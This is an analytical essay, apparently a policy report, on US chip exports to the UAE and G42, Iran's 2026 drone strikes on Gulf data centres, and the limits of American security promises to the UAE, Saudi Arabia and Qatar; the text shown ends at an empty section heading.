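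The UAE also depends on foreign workers. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15 per cent of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with nearly 70 per cent in the United States. Many of the rest could leave if the war continued.

G42's history is the best evidence that the United States has the stronger bargaining position. The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes what the company has conceded to keep buying chips. In 2024 it gave up Huawei's equipment, accepted Microsoft on its board and gave Microsoft audit rights. By February 2026 G42 was building a monitoring system so that American officials could check that nobody was using its Emirati clusters in breach of export rules. By September, according to a Bloomberg report that The Next Web summarises, its executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority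 of the company to Americans. Another option was to set up a new company in the United States. G42 declined to comment on the talks.

Gulf governments gained control of their oil from foreign companies over time, a pattern known as the obsolescing bargain. The Saudi state, for example, bought out Aramco's American owners in stages that ended in 1980. With chips, by contrast, the foreign supplier has gained ground each time the permission came up for renewal, and it may end up with the host's national AI company.

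Commerce wrote the list of approved companies without a vote in Congress and could rewrite it the same way. American owners would make a change less likely by lobbying against it, but they could not rule it out. The Next Web's argument that American ownership would turn a licence into a property right, because ownership would never need renewing, therefore seems too strong.

### Two governments with authority over one building

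The UAE would keep some power over the campus no matter who owned the chips. It could send in inspectors, cut off the electricity or order a company to hand over data. Under international law, a state has authority over its territory and some authority over its own citizens and companies abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Abu Dhabi therefore answers to both governments.

In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common this is, using public reports on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. They recorded who operated each project and weighted the projects by investment, as a rough stand-in for computing power. American companies operated 18 per cent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 per cent of the investment. Among projects with a stated AI purpose, those run by American companies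 accounted for 56 per cent of the investment and those run by domestic companies for 19 per cent. The researchers conclude that building data centres at home does not guarantee a country control over them if foreigners run them.

Combining this with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, they calculate that Washington could claim some legal authority over 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76 per cent of the total. A legal claim is weaker than control, because enforcing it may need the company's cooperation and the host's consent. The data are also incomplete, with no operator identified for projects worth 36 per cent of the investment, and they end in the third quarter of 2024, before the Abu Dhabi campus was announced.

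The finding suggests that American influence over the campus would outlast the export licences. Once a chip is in Abu Dhabi, the United States can no longer block its export, but it can still give orders to an American operator. Richardson and colleagues suggest that operators could keep records and enforce rules on computing power already exported. If G42 became American, Washington would have that kind of authority over nearly every large operator on the site. American chips add to Washington's influence, since the researchers found American-designed processors in every AI project for which they had details.

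### Could China use the chips?

A Chinese company can rent time on chips in the UAE over the internet, without having to smuggle them out. Just Security warns that the July rule removed the limits on such rentals, because the Commerce Department had imposed them as conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needs.

Covington's reading is less alarming. Exporters still need a licence to send chips to a company with its headquarters or parent company in China, even inside the UAE. They also need one if they know that a Chinese company will use the chips to train AI models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. But a Chinese firm that rented chips to train an ordinary commercial model would apparently fall outside these rules, even though the model might have military uses later. The G42 monitoring system could reveal such a customer, if it works as American officials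 hope, but the rules might not forbid the rental.

Spies could also steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, which anyone could use to run a copy. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that "the UAE has been a great partner with Iran," referring to the Iran war, but that this did not show it could keep a data centre secure.

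Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the critics' commentary inaccurate (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*), but his company gains from the rule. The Commerce Department keeps an export control officer in the UAE. In November the UAE joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of AI technology (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had found that the earlier Gulf deals still needed formal oversight, which the declaration does not provide.

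Refusing to sell chips has risks too. After the 2023 export controls, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few or no limits on their use, according to ECFR. CNAS argues that the United States should supply partners with enough computing power to keep them away from China, while training the most advanced models at home or with its closest allies. A five-gigawatt campus open to the leading American developers could conflict with that advice if they train their most advanced models there.

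### Business ties between the two countries' leaders

Shortly before Trump returned to office in January 2025, a company linked to Sheikh Tahnoon bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business that the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff, founded. Just Security puts the price at half a billion dollars.

MGX, the company whose applications Commerce promised to favour, also used World Liberty's stablecoin for its $2 billion investment in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for a dollar. The issuer invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest, so at 4 per cent it would earn about $80 million a year from the MGX deal for as long as the tokens stayed in use.

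Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee counted at least ten policy actions benefiting the UAE since the World Liberty investment, including arms deals and access to chips. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove suggested that the July rule "could be an illegal pay-to-play scheme". The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, disputed the accusation before Congress in February, saying the UAE could have obtained the technology anyway because the United States wants to export AI chips. Nobody has made a finding of wrongdoing.

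The order of events fits both the critics' suspicion and Helberg's account. Humain and G42 each received approval for 35,000 chips on the same day, which suggests a general policy of selling to the Gulf, although the Trump family also has property deals in Saudi Arabia. The July upgrade went only to the UAE, whose leaders had both helped in the war and invested in World Liberty, so its timing doesn't show which explanation is right. If the money did help, its influence may end when Trump leaves office in January 2029, and much of the campus could still be unbuilt then.

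## Iran's attacks on Gulf data centres in 2026

The war with Iran damaged data centres in the UAE, though it also helped the country get better access to American chips. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader. Iran fired back the same day at Israel and at Arab states that host American forces. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres. Nine months later, the war is still going on.

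### Three damaged data centres

Cheap Iranian Shahed drones, which explode on impact, directly hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Joseph Jarnecki and Noah Sylvia describe the strikes in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. They write that nobody had previously used physical force against the public cloud, the data centres that rent out computing to any customer.

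The data centres Iran hit were ordinary cloud sites, not the giant AI clusters that Gulf governments have promised. Their failure interrupted banking, payments and consumer services in a region of 50 million people, according to Joseph Farsakh's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI* (CSIS).

Amazon divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a customer who keeps copies in two zones can stay online if one fails. One of the UAE region's three zones caught fire on 1 March, and Amazon reported power problems in another the same day, so even customers with copies in two zones could have lost service.

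Saudi Aramco repaired Abqaiq within weeks of the 2019 attack, but on 15 September, six and a half months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" held only in the worst-hit Emirati zone (Haranas, 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). The Bahrain region is in effect offline after damage across several zones. Early accounts described debris hitting one building there, so either later attacks did further damage or those accounts understated it.

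Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* that customers in both countries permanently lost data. Other customers had already moved. Amazon advised customers soon after the strikes to shift their work to other regions, and in September it was still telling them to leave, with no date for recovery, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

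Unlike an oil field, data can be moved out of a country at risk. Jarnecki and Sylvia point out that Ukraine kept expanding its digital public services under Russian attack, and that Estonia has a "data embassy", a store of government records on servers abroad. A country that requires its data to stay at home gives up some of this protection.

### Iran's stated reason and its list of targets

The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, Iran's most powerful military force, told state media that it had attacked the data centres to find out what part they played in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In saying so, the Guard came close to admitting that it did not know. Disabling a data centre might conceivably reveal its role, if some military system then stopped working.

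After the strikes, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of targets the Guard regarded as legitimate. Farsakh counts 29 technology sites on it, in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel, and says they belonged to Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. He does not mention any in Saudi Arabia, where Amazon had committed $5.3 billion to an AI hub and Nvidia was to supply up to 600,000 chips to Humain.

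On 2 April Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and two days later an Oracle building there suffered minor damage. The same month Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map that purported to show the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The site's location had not been public, but two people confirmed to Reuters that it is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has come under attack during the war. Iran does not appear to have struck the site.

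### The war in December 2026

A ceasefire began on 8 April, and in June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that allowed 60 days to negotiate a final deal. The ceasefire collapsed on 8 July. Fighting since then has been intermittent and mostly about shipping, with the US Navy blockading Iran's ports and Iran attacking tankers in the Strait of Hormuz.

Two rounds of diplomacy this autumn failed to end the war. In September, negotiators in New York discussed a phased deal in which Iran would reopen the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its blockade (The Straits Times, *US and Iran discuss phased deal to reopen Hormuz*, 2026). Further talks through Qatari mediators had produced altered proposals but no breakthrough by 2 November (Al-Monitor, *Iran says contacts over ending war continue*, 2026).

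On 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The American military says it has turned back 163 vessels under the blockade and guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out of the Gulf with 2 billion barrels of oil, roughly a hundred days of normal traffic. President Trump has said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes. Stephen N R's *Trump says US 'kicking the hell out of Iran'* reports that Iran's armed forces chief has threatened to retaliate against energy sites across the region if anyone attacks the country's energy industry again.

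### What else Iran hit

Data centres were a tiny part of what Iran attacked. By 6 May it had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones, of which 403 got through and hit something (Soliman 2026, *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans*). If one drone struck each of the two Emirati buildings, those two strikes were about half a per cent of the hits. On the day of the Amazon strikes, a drone also hit Dubai's main airport, fire broke out at its largest port, and drones struck a French naval base in Abu Dhabi.

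| Target | What happened | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon data centres, UAE and Bahrain | Two direct hits and debris damage on 1 March | Permanent loss of data, and the Bahrain region still offline in September |
| Dubai International Airport | Drone strikes, including one on a fuel tank | Brief closures |
| Ruwais refinery, Abu Dhabi | Fire after a drone strike | Shutdown of a plant that can process 922,000 barrels a day |
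| Al Taweelah aluminium smelter, Abu Dhabi | Missile and drone damage | Up to a year to restore production |
| Ras Laffan gas complex, Qatar | Strikes on the state energy company's plants | A halt to liquefied gas production, with European gas prices at a four-year high |
| Strait of Hormuz | Closure by Iran | 6.7 million barrels a day of lost export capacity |

The closure of the Strait of Hormuz did far more economic damage than Iran's attacks on three cloud sites. Losing 6.7 million barrels of oil a day would cost about $614 million a day at December's price. Over ten weeks, that is roughly the $44 billion that Epoch AI gives as the typical cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The actual loss has been smaller because some of the oil has since left by pipeline or under American escort.

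Drivers and factories around the world paid more for oil and gas, whereas the Amazon failures mainly hurt customers in the region. Amazon had committed $220 billion to new infrastructure in 2026, so it could afford to abandon a few buildings.

The economic damage was projected to fall most heavily on Kuwait and Qatar, not on the countries with the largest AI plans. Farsakh cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a prolonged war could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14 per cent each, the UAE's by about 5 per cent and Saudi Arabia's by about 3 per cent. Kuwait and Qatar ship nearly all their oil and gas through the Strait of Hormuz, while Saudi Arabia and the UAE have pipelines that avoid it. For the UAE, 5 per cent would be about $27 billion, almost the price of Stargate UAE.

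### Why Iran attacked the data centres

Jarnecki and Sylvia think it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two Emirati sites, because its attacks on the Gulf had been fairly precise and a Shahed can easily hit something as large as a data centre. They acknowledge that a junior commander may have chosen the targets and that the debris in Bahrain could have been an accident.

Iran may have attacked the data centres because they provided computing power, because they were American property serving the American military, or because they were easy targets in countries that host American forces.

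Soliman believes that Iran was targeting the Gulf's computing power. Data centres are central to the region's plans for life after oil, and he thinks Iran wanted to make investors hesitate over AI projects there. The best evidence is the April video threatening Stargate UAE. The site was still under construction and could not have been running anything for the American military, so the threat was mostly to the investment. But Iran also frightened investors by attacking hotels and airports, and it used very little of its arsenal on data centres.

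Iran's list suggests that ownership mattered more. Alibaba and other Chinese companies also have data centres in the region, but the companies that Farsakh and RUSI name from the list are all American. Some have close military ties. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth $9 billion, and Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. Amazon also hosts Maven, a Palantir system that American forces use to manage battlefield information.

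There is better evidence of what Iran believed about the data centres than of whether the bombed buildings did any military work. Farsakh says the Amazon infrastructure running Gulf banks and civil services was at the same time processing targeting data for American operations, but he gives no evidence. Jarnecki and Sylvia consider it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces used these sites, and think the strikes were mostly a message to anyone supporting the American military. Both accounts could be right if Farsakh means Amazon's cloud as a whole rather than the bombed buildings.

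The argument that Iran hit data centres because they were easy targets rests on the other entries in the table. An airport and an aluminium smelter have little in common with a cloud region except that they are large, exposed and in a country that hosts American forces. Iran had declared that any country whose territory its enemies used for attacks was a legitimate target. Bahrain has the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet but no gigawatt AI campus, and its Amazon region fared at least as badly as the Emirati one.

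American ownership and exposure explain most of this. Iran attacked the UAE and Bahrain because of their ties to the United States and, once it was attacking them, picked out Amazon as an American company with military customers. If the UAE had had no data centres, Iran would almost certainly have attacked it anyway and sent those drones elsewhere, so compute did not draw the UAE into the war. But the data centres were more than incidental damage, because they gave Iran another kind of target and a military justification for hitting it. This partly supports the prediction about entanglement. An attack on Stargate UAE that spared the neighbouring air base would be much stronger evidence that Iran wanted to destroy AI capacity in particular.

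### A host cannot prove that its data centre is civilian

The laws of war protect a data centre that does only civilian work. If it also does military work, an enemy may attack it, but only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. For the Amazon sites, that harm would include failed payments and the loss of people's records as well as any deaths. Jarnecki and Sylvia doubt that the strikes would meet this test even if the buildings did handle some American or Israeli military work.

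Armies can't easily apply the law of war to the cloud, because cloud companies do not publish lists of their customers or say which buildings hold whose data. Work can also move between sites almost without interruption. An enemy therefore has to guess whose data a building holds, and the host government may not know much more. According to Farsakh, Washington did not meaningfully consult Gulf governments about its military operations before the strikes on Iran began. Gulf states had wanted data centres at home to control their own data, but they ended up with little control.

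A government that rents land to an American cloud company may be hosting a foreign military's software without being told, which can make it a target. Oil exporters did not really face this risk, because a government that sells crude knows where its fields are and roughly who buys from them.

### The new plan for the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first attacks. By September they were likely to replace the single campus in Abu Dhabi with a network of data centres across the country, four people familiar with the project told Reuters. The first gigawatt will still go ahead at the original site, with changes to protect it from air attacks.

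The new design includes interceptors for drones and missiles, and equipment to jam their signals. Builders are also likely to use blast-resistant concrete and add spare power and cooling systems. A data centre without cooling has to shut down even if its chips are intact. Officials are considering putting some buildings underground and the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Most of the UAE is flat desert, but the northern and eastern emirates of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah have mountains.

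How much of this will happen is uncertain. The news agency could not establish how close the authorities were to a final plan, or how it would affect the cost and timetable. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it kept the details under continuous review. OpenAI reported good progress.

Splitting a five-gigawatt campus into ten sites would limit the damage from any one attack, but each site would still hold about $22 billion of buildings and equipment, and there would be ten places to defend. Rock protects servers better than it protects the power lines and cables that feed them. Iran can also reach Fujairah, whose oil port it attacked several times this spring.

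Putting military data in the same network as civilian data would also give an enemy a better legal case for attacking some of the buildings. Separate military sites would help if an enemy could distinguish them from civilian ones and chose to do so.

Soliman thinks defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible", pointing out that about 93 per cent of Iran's missiles and 95 per cent of its drones failed to get through. Those rates are impressive across a wide area, but less reassuring for a single building that an enemy badly wants to hit. If each drone independently has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 at one site has a 64 per cent chance of at least one hit, and one who sends 50 has a 92 per cent chance. Two direct hits were enough to do lasting damage to Amazon's Emirati cloud region.

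Defences around a particular site could do better than the average. Soliman says each large cluster could have dedicated air defences, or data centres could rely on the national system, as hospitals and power grids do. He suggests that the choice should depend on size and purpose, since a 50-megawatt site may serve local businesses while a five-gigawatt cluster is strategic infrastructure. Defending a few points usually costs less than defending a whole country, but a cheap drone can still force the defender to use a much more expensive interceptor. Jarnecki and Sylvia say one aim of Iran's campaign was to run down Gulf stocks of air defences.

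### Insurance and the other Gulf projects

Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership with Qatar's sovereign wealth fund would go ahead despite the attacks. Farsakh and Soliman both cite this as a sign of confidence. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar had been planning a combined 8 to 10 gigawatts of data centre capacity, and none has publicly abandoned its target.

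The big American cloud companies have been more cautious. In May, Soliman wrote that they had said little about their plans and some were waiting to see how the war ended. People in the industry told him that work could quickly speed up again once the outlook was clearer. In many of these deals the Gulf state provides the capital, which makes it easier for the American company to stay. It also puts much of the risk of war on the state's treasury, and so on the oil money that the data centres are supposed to replace.

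Farsakh asks what war-risk insurance would cost for projects this large, and how a board could justify a ten-year commitment within range of Iranian missiles. Nobody has published a market price. Just Security's calculation assumed a rate of 0.5 per cent a year, at which an insurer would break even if it lost the whole site about once in 200 years. That looks optimistic after this spring's attacks.

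At 5 per cent, or one total loss in 20 years, the annual premium on a typical one-gigawatt data centre would be $2.2 billion. That would exceed the $1.2 billion surplus on IREN's contract with Microsoft, the cheapest of the long contracts compared earlier, and take nearly half of the surplus at Nscale's average price. These illustrative premiums show that Gulf projects could survive a moderate rise in insurance costs but not a very large one, unless governments carried the risk.

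### Did siding with Washington make the Gulf safer?

Gulf states invested trillions of dollars in the United States on the understanding that American protection required alignment. Farsakh reports that royal advisers now ask whether alignment made them safer or "paint[ed] a target" on them. He notes that the UAE went furthest, signing the Abraham Accords with Israel in 2020 and working closely with Israeli intelligence. He argues that Iran attacked Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait less fiercely because they kept more distance.

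The numbers fit his argument fairly well. By 10 May the UAE's defences had destroyed more than 2,800 Iranian missiles and drones, well over a third of the number that Soliman gives for the whole war. Qatar also hosts a major American air base, so the presence of American forces alone can't explain the difference. But the UAE is also close to Iran, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it had struck Iranian territory by early April, which would have given Iran another reason to attack. Keeping some distance did little to protect the others, as Qatar lost its gas production and Kuwait could barely export oil.

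Soliman addresses a different question, whether Iran frightened investors away from Gulf computing. He says Iran failed because the region still has capital, cheap energy and a good location. His argument about location rests on latency, the delay between a user's request and the system's response. A signal takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the east coast of the United States. This gives the Gulf an advantage over the east coast in serving South Asia, but not over a data centre in Mumbai. The advantage also matters less for AI models that take several seconds to write an answer.

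He offers three precedents on capital. Ukraine built up its defence industry under Russian bombardment, South Korea began an industrial drive after the United States announced a partial troop withdrawal, and Taiwan created the world's leading chip industry under threat of invasion. Each government was building industries that its own survival might depend on. Gulf rulers may see AI the same way, but the American companies they need as tenants can go elsewhere.

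Soliman published his article on 22 May, during the ceasefire, and later events have partly contradicted him. The ceasefire has collapsed, Amazon has told its customers to leave, and the UAE is redesigning its largest project. But the first buildings at Stargate UAE are finished, and no Gulf government has given up. Iran seems to have made computing in the Gulf slower and more expensive to build, a bigger effect than Soliman acknowledged, though smaller than the one he thinks Iran wanted. The UAE now plans to spread capacity over several sites, as he recommended.

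Even Farsakh doubts that Gulf money will move out of technology. He expects the monarchies to seek more independence from Washington while keeping their business ties, with Qatar and Kuwait as the model. The UAE has so far gone the other way. In early May its ambassador in Washington, Yousef al-Otaiba, said that his country was "all in on American tech".

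## American security promises to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Between September 2024 and November 2025, the United States made new security promises to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar. The firmest promise went to Qatar, which plans about half a gigawatt of data centres. The UAE and Saudi Arabia each plan several gigawatts, so one of them should have received the firmest promise if computing power brought protection.

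| | UAE | Saudi Arabia | Qatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned compute | Five gigawatts, first planned as a single campus | 1.9 gigawatts by 2030, 6 by 2034 | About half a gigawatt by 2030 |
| Main air base that American forces use | Al Dhafra | Prince Sultan | Al Udeid |
| American troops before the war, roughly | 3,500 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| Latest promise | Major Defense Partner, September 2024 | Strategic Defense Agreement, November 2025 | Executive order, September 2025 |
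| What Washington must do if someone attacks | Nothing specified | Nothing in the published summary | "All lawful and appropriate measures" |

### Qatar's guarantee by executive order

In June 2025 Iran fired missiles at Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the region, in response to the American bombing of its nuclear sites. On 9 September Israel bombed a building in Doha, Qatar's capital, where Hamas officials were discussing a Gaza ceasefire proposal that President Trump had endorsed. The strike killed six people but missed its targets. Two countries had attacked Qatar within three months, and Washington had done little about either attack. Trump had even praised Iran for being "very nice" in limiting its strike, according to the Middle East Institute. Qatar suspended its mediation between Israel and Hamas and sent its prime minister to Washington.

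On 29 September Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Assuring the Security of the State of Qatar* (2025), which made it American policy to "guarantee the security and territorial integrity" of Qatar against attacks from abroad. Under the order, the United States would regard an armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as "a threat to the peace and security of the United States" and respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", including military ones if necessary. On the same day, at Trump's insistence, Israel's prime minister telephoned his Qatari counterpart to apologise and promised not to violate Qatar's sovereignty again.

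Trump's executive order on Qatar goes well beyond Truman's 1950 letter, in which a threat to Saudi Arabia was only a matter of "immediate concern". CSIS's *Why Trump's Executive Order on Qatar Marks a Historic Shift* calls the guarantee unprecedented for an Arab country. The United States last made a comparable commitment in its 1960 treaty with Japan.

Trump's order on Qatar binds the officials who work for the president. As long as it stands, the Secretary of War has to keep joint plans with Qatar for a rapid response to an attack, and the Secretary of State has to reaffirm the security assurance. But the order is not an agreement between two countries, so international law does not govern it, and the Senate never voted on it. It also includes the usual clause that nobody can enforce it in court. The president decides what response is "appropriate", so he could answer an attack with only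 sanctions or a protest.

NATO members have a similar freedom, because each promises only such action "as it deems necessary" if an ally is attacked. The promise to Qatar is weaker mainly because it is easier to withdraw. Congress has passed a law to stop a president leaving NATO on his own authority, while the next president could easily reverse the Qatar order, according to CSIS. But a president who wants to keep the Al Udeid air base has a good reason to leave the order in place.

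### What Saudi Arabia and the UAE received

Saudi Arabia had wanted a mutual defence treaty for years. President Biden's administration would agree to one only if Saudi Arabia recognised Israel, a condition that Trump did not impose on Qatar. Before Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman visited Washington in November 2025, officials on both sides expected him to get a guarantee like Qatar's. He did not get one, possibly because he was still reluctant to recognise Israel.

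He signed a Strategic Defense Agreement instead. According to the White House's summary, the agreement makes it easier for American arms companies to operate in the kingdom, brings in Saudi money towards American military costs, and affirms that the Saudis see the United States as their "primary strategic partner". All three are things Saudi Arabia offers, and the summary contains no American promise to fight.

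Trump also agreed to sell the kingdom F-35 fighter jets and said he would make it a major non-NATO ally. That legal status makes it easier for a country to buy and borrow American military equipment, but the State Department has long said that it involves no security commitment. Qatar has had the status since 2022, and Doha was still attacked.

The Commerce Department approved chips for Humain the same week, but probably not as part of a defence bargain, since G42 received the same approval without a new defence agreement.

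The UAE also had reason to want a guarantee. In January 2022 Yemen's Houthi movement attacked Abu Dhabi with missiles and drones, killing three people, and Emirati leaders thought the American response was slow and weak. In September 2024 Biden named the country a Major Defense Partner, a title that only India had held. In a joint statement with the UAE's president, he said this would allow "unprecedented cooperation" in training and exercises. The statement included no promise about what the United States would do if someone attacked the UAE. In May 2025 the two countries' defence ministers signed a letter of intent to deepen the partnership, and their presidents unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

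### Why Qatar received the firmest promise

Qatar could offer several things unrelated to chips. It had spent more than $8 billion since 2003 on Al Udeid, the regional headquarters of Central Command. It had negotiated for Washington with the Taliban, Iran and Hamas, and Trump needed its help to end the war in Gaza. It had also promised more than $243 billion in contracts and investments, done business with Trump's family and given him a $400 million aircraft.

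Money can't be the whole explanation, because the UAE had pledged far more, $1.4 trillion. The timing suggests that the attack on Doha was also a reason. If an American partner could bomb the host of the most important American base in the region without consequences, every other Gulf monarchy had reason to doubt American protection. Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan about a week after the strike, which must have made the danger clear to American officials.

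But an attack doesn't automatically produce a guarantee either. In 2026 Iran attacked the UAE much more heavily than Israel had attacked Qatar, and in July Washington rewarded the UAE, which has a large compute project, with easier access to chips and military goods. Qatar, which hosts a large American base, had received a promise of defence.

This is fairly strong evidence that planned compute did not determine who got a guarantee, though there are only three cases. It is weaker evidence about compute that already exists. The Abu Dhabi campus had no finished buildings when Trump signed the Qatar order, and a president might care more about a cluster that American companies already depended on. The order could also protect some compute by accident, since data centres probably count as critical infrastructure. Qatar's half a gigawatt would then come under an explicit American guarantee, while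 the five gigawatts planned in the UAE would not.

### The Pax Silica declaration

The United States has also built a set of agreements around AI. It launched the largest, Pax Silica, with six other countries on 12 December 2025. The name combines silicon with Pax Romana, the peace that Rome imposed on its empire. According to the State Department, as quoted in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*, countries had never before organised around computing power, silicon, minerals and energy as shared strategic assets. Qatar and the UAE joined in January 2026, a few weeks before the war. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, counted 25 signatories by August.

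If compute were bringing protection as oil did, one would look for it in the *Pax Silica Declaration*. Its signatories describe AI as important to their "mutual security" and say that they want to build trusted networks, including data centres, and cooperate in protecting sensitive technology and critical infrastructure. But they want to protect these from "undue access, influence, or control", which is the language of investment screening and export controls. The declaration does not mention armed attack or military help.

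The Pax Silica signatories also use much softer language than Trump did in the Qatar order. He wrote that the United States "shall" regard an attack as a threat and "shall" respond, while the signatories affirm, recognise, believe, encourage and seek. Even on access to technology, where the Gulf states have most to gain, the signatories promise only to "endeavor" to provide it to trusted partners.

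The officials behind Pax Silica present it as a way to make allies safer through private investment. They expect countries with money in each other's factories and data centres to look after each other. That may be true over time, but the declaration gives a government under missile attack no new claim to help.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, eight and a half months into the war, ten members of Pax Silica signed the San Francisco Declaration. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. Saudi Arabia did not sign, although its plans for data centres are far larger than Qatar's.

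The signatories agreed on two categories to protect, according to the Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Sensitive technologies include materials, components and know-how that a hostile government could use for military advantage or economic pressure. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems. The concern about infrastructure covers "disruption" and "degradation", which would also describe what Iranian drones did to Amazon's data centres.

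The signatories come close to the language of an alliance in one sentence, where they affirm that "the security of each participant is strengthened by the vigilance of all". This is an agreement to be watchful, and it lacks the promise NATO members make to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. The State Department's account of the declaration contains no duty to defend anyone, and the five working groups it proposes deal with policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and the security and resilience of AI.

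Even the economic promises are vague. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found that the signatories had not settled how to carry them out. In March the State Department had said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but the outlet could not establish how much of that Congress had provided or the department had spent. The full $250 million would cover about half a per cent of the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre.

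### Task Force Talon Synapse

The third agreement is military. On 28 July 2026 US Central Command (CENTCOM) announced that it would set up an AI unit with the UAE in Abu Dhabi, called Task Force Talon Synapse. About 20 Americans and Emiratis would use AI to support intelligence work, protect critical infrastructure and monitor regional security (CENTCOM, 2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, had discussed the idea the year before with Sheikh Tahnoon, the Emirati national security adviser who chairs G42.

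CENTCOM's announcement contains no commitment to defend the UAE. A spokesman told DefenseScoop (2026) that on the day it came out, the two countries had not yet signed the memorandum of understanding that was to be the first step. A later report, *Abu Dhabi to host new UAE-US military AI unit* (Ata, 2026), still described the unit as planned.

Twenty people add little to the thousands of American troops who were already in the UAE. But the unit might help to defend data centres if its work on critical infrastructure included spotting drones earlier or deciding which sites to protect first. It could also make data centres more attractive targets if it ran its software in a commercial one.

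The three agreements therefore give the Gulf states closer business and technical ties with Washington, but their published terms do not oblige the US to defend them. In June, when asked about the US-UAE AI partnership, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, praised the UAE for "the courage that they've demonstrated throughout this incredibly trying time" (The National, *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026).

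### The promises in the war

A security guarantee is meant mainly to deter attacks, but the American guarantee to Qatar did not stop Iran from striking the gas complex at Ras Laffan, which is clearly critical infrastructure.

Iran attacked Qatar less fiercely than the UAE, which had no American security guarantee. The order guaranteeing Qatar's security may explain this, but Qatar had also kept more distance from Israel and is farther from the main fighting around the Strait of Hormuz. We can't tell from the war how much each of these mattered.

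Deterrence may have failed because the United States had started the war. A guarantee works by threatening an attacker with American force, which Iran already faced, so it had little left to lose by hitting Qatar. The promise may have worked better against Israel, which depends on American weapons and had apologised under American pressure.

If deterrence fails, the patron is supposed to help with the defence. Gulf states did much of the defending themselves. The UAE's own forces shot down Iranian missiles and drones with American and other systems, and it is unclear how many others American crews shot down. In May the NESA Center's *Calculated Restraint Gulf Strategy in the Iran Conflict* (2026) predicted that in any confrontation with Iran the United States would protect its own forces first, Israel second and the Gulf states third. This was a general judgement, not a record of what happened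 in this conflict. But no country has enough interceptors to cover everything, so the United States was bound to have some such ranking.

The United States gave its most visible protection to oil. Its military guided commercial ships out of the Gulf, much as it had escorted Kuwaiti tankers in 1987. It has announced no comparable effort for data centres, probably because losing a cloud region in Bahrain does not affect what American drivers pay for fuel the way losing a tanker cargo does.

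The last part of a guarantee is the response to an attack. According to the Middle East Institute, the United States did not retaliate when Iran struck Saudi oil facilities in 2019 and Al Udeid air base in Qatar in 2025. In 2026 the United States was bombing Iran before any missile had reached Qatar, so no American attack can be attributed to the Qatar order. Trump could claim that he had used every military measure the order mentions, but Qatar could reply that he had used them for his own war.

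### The case that the guarantee failed

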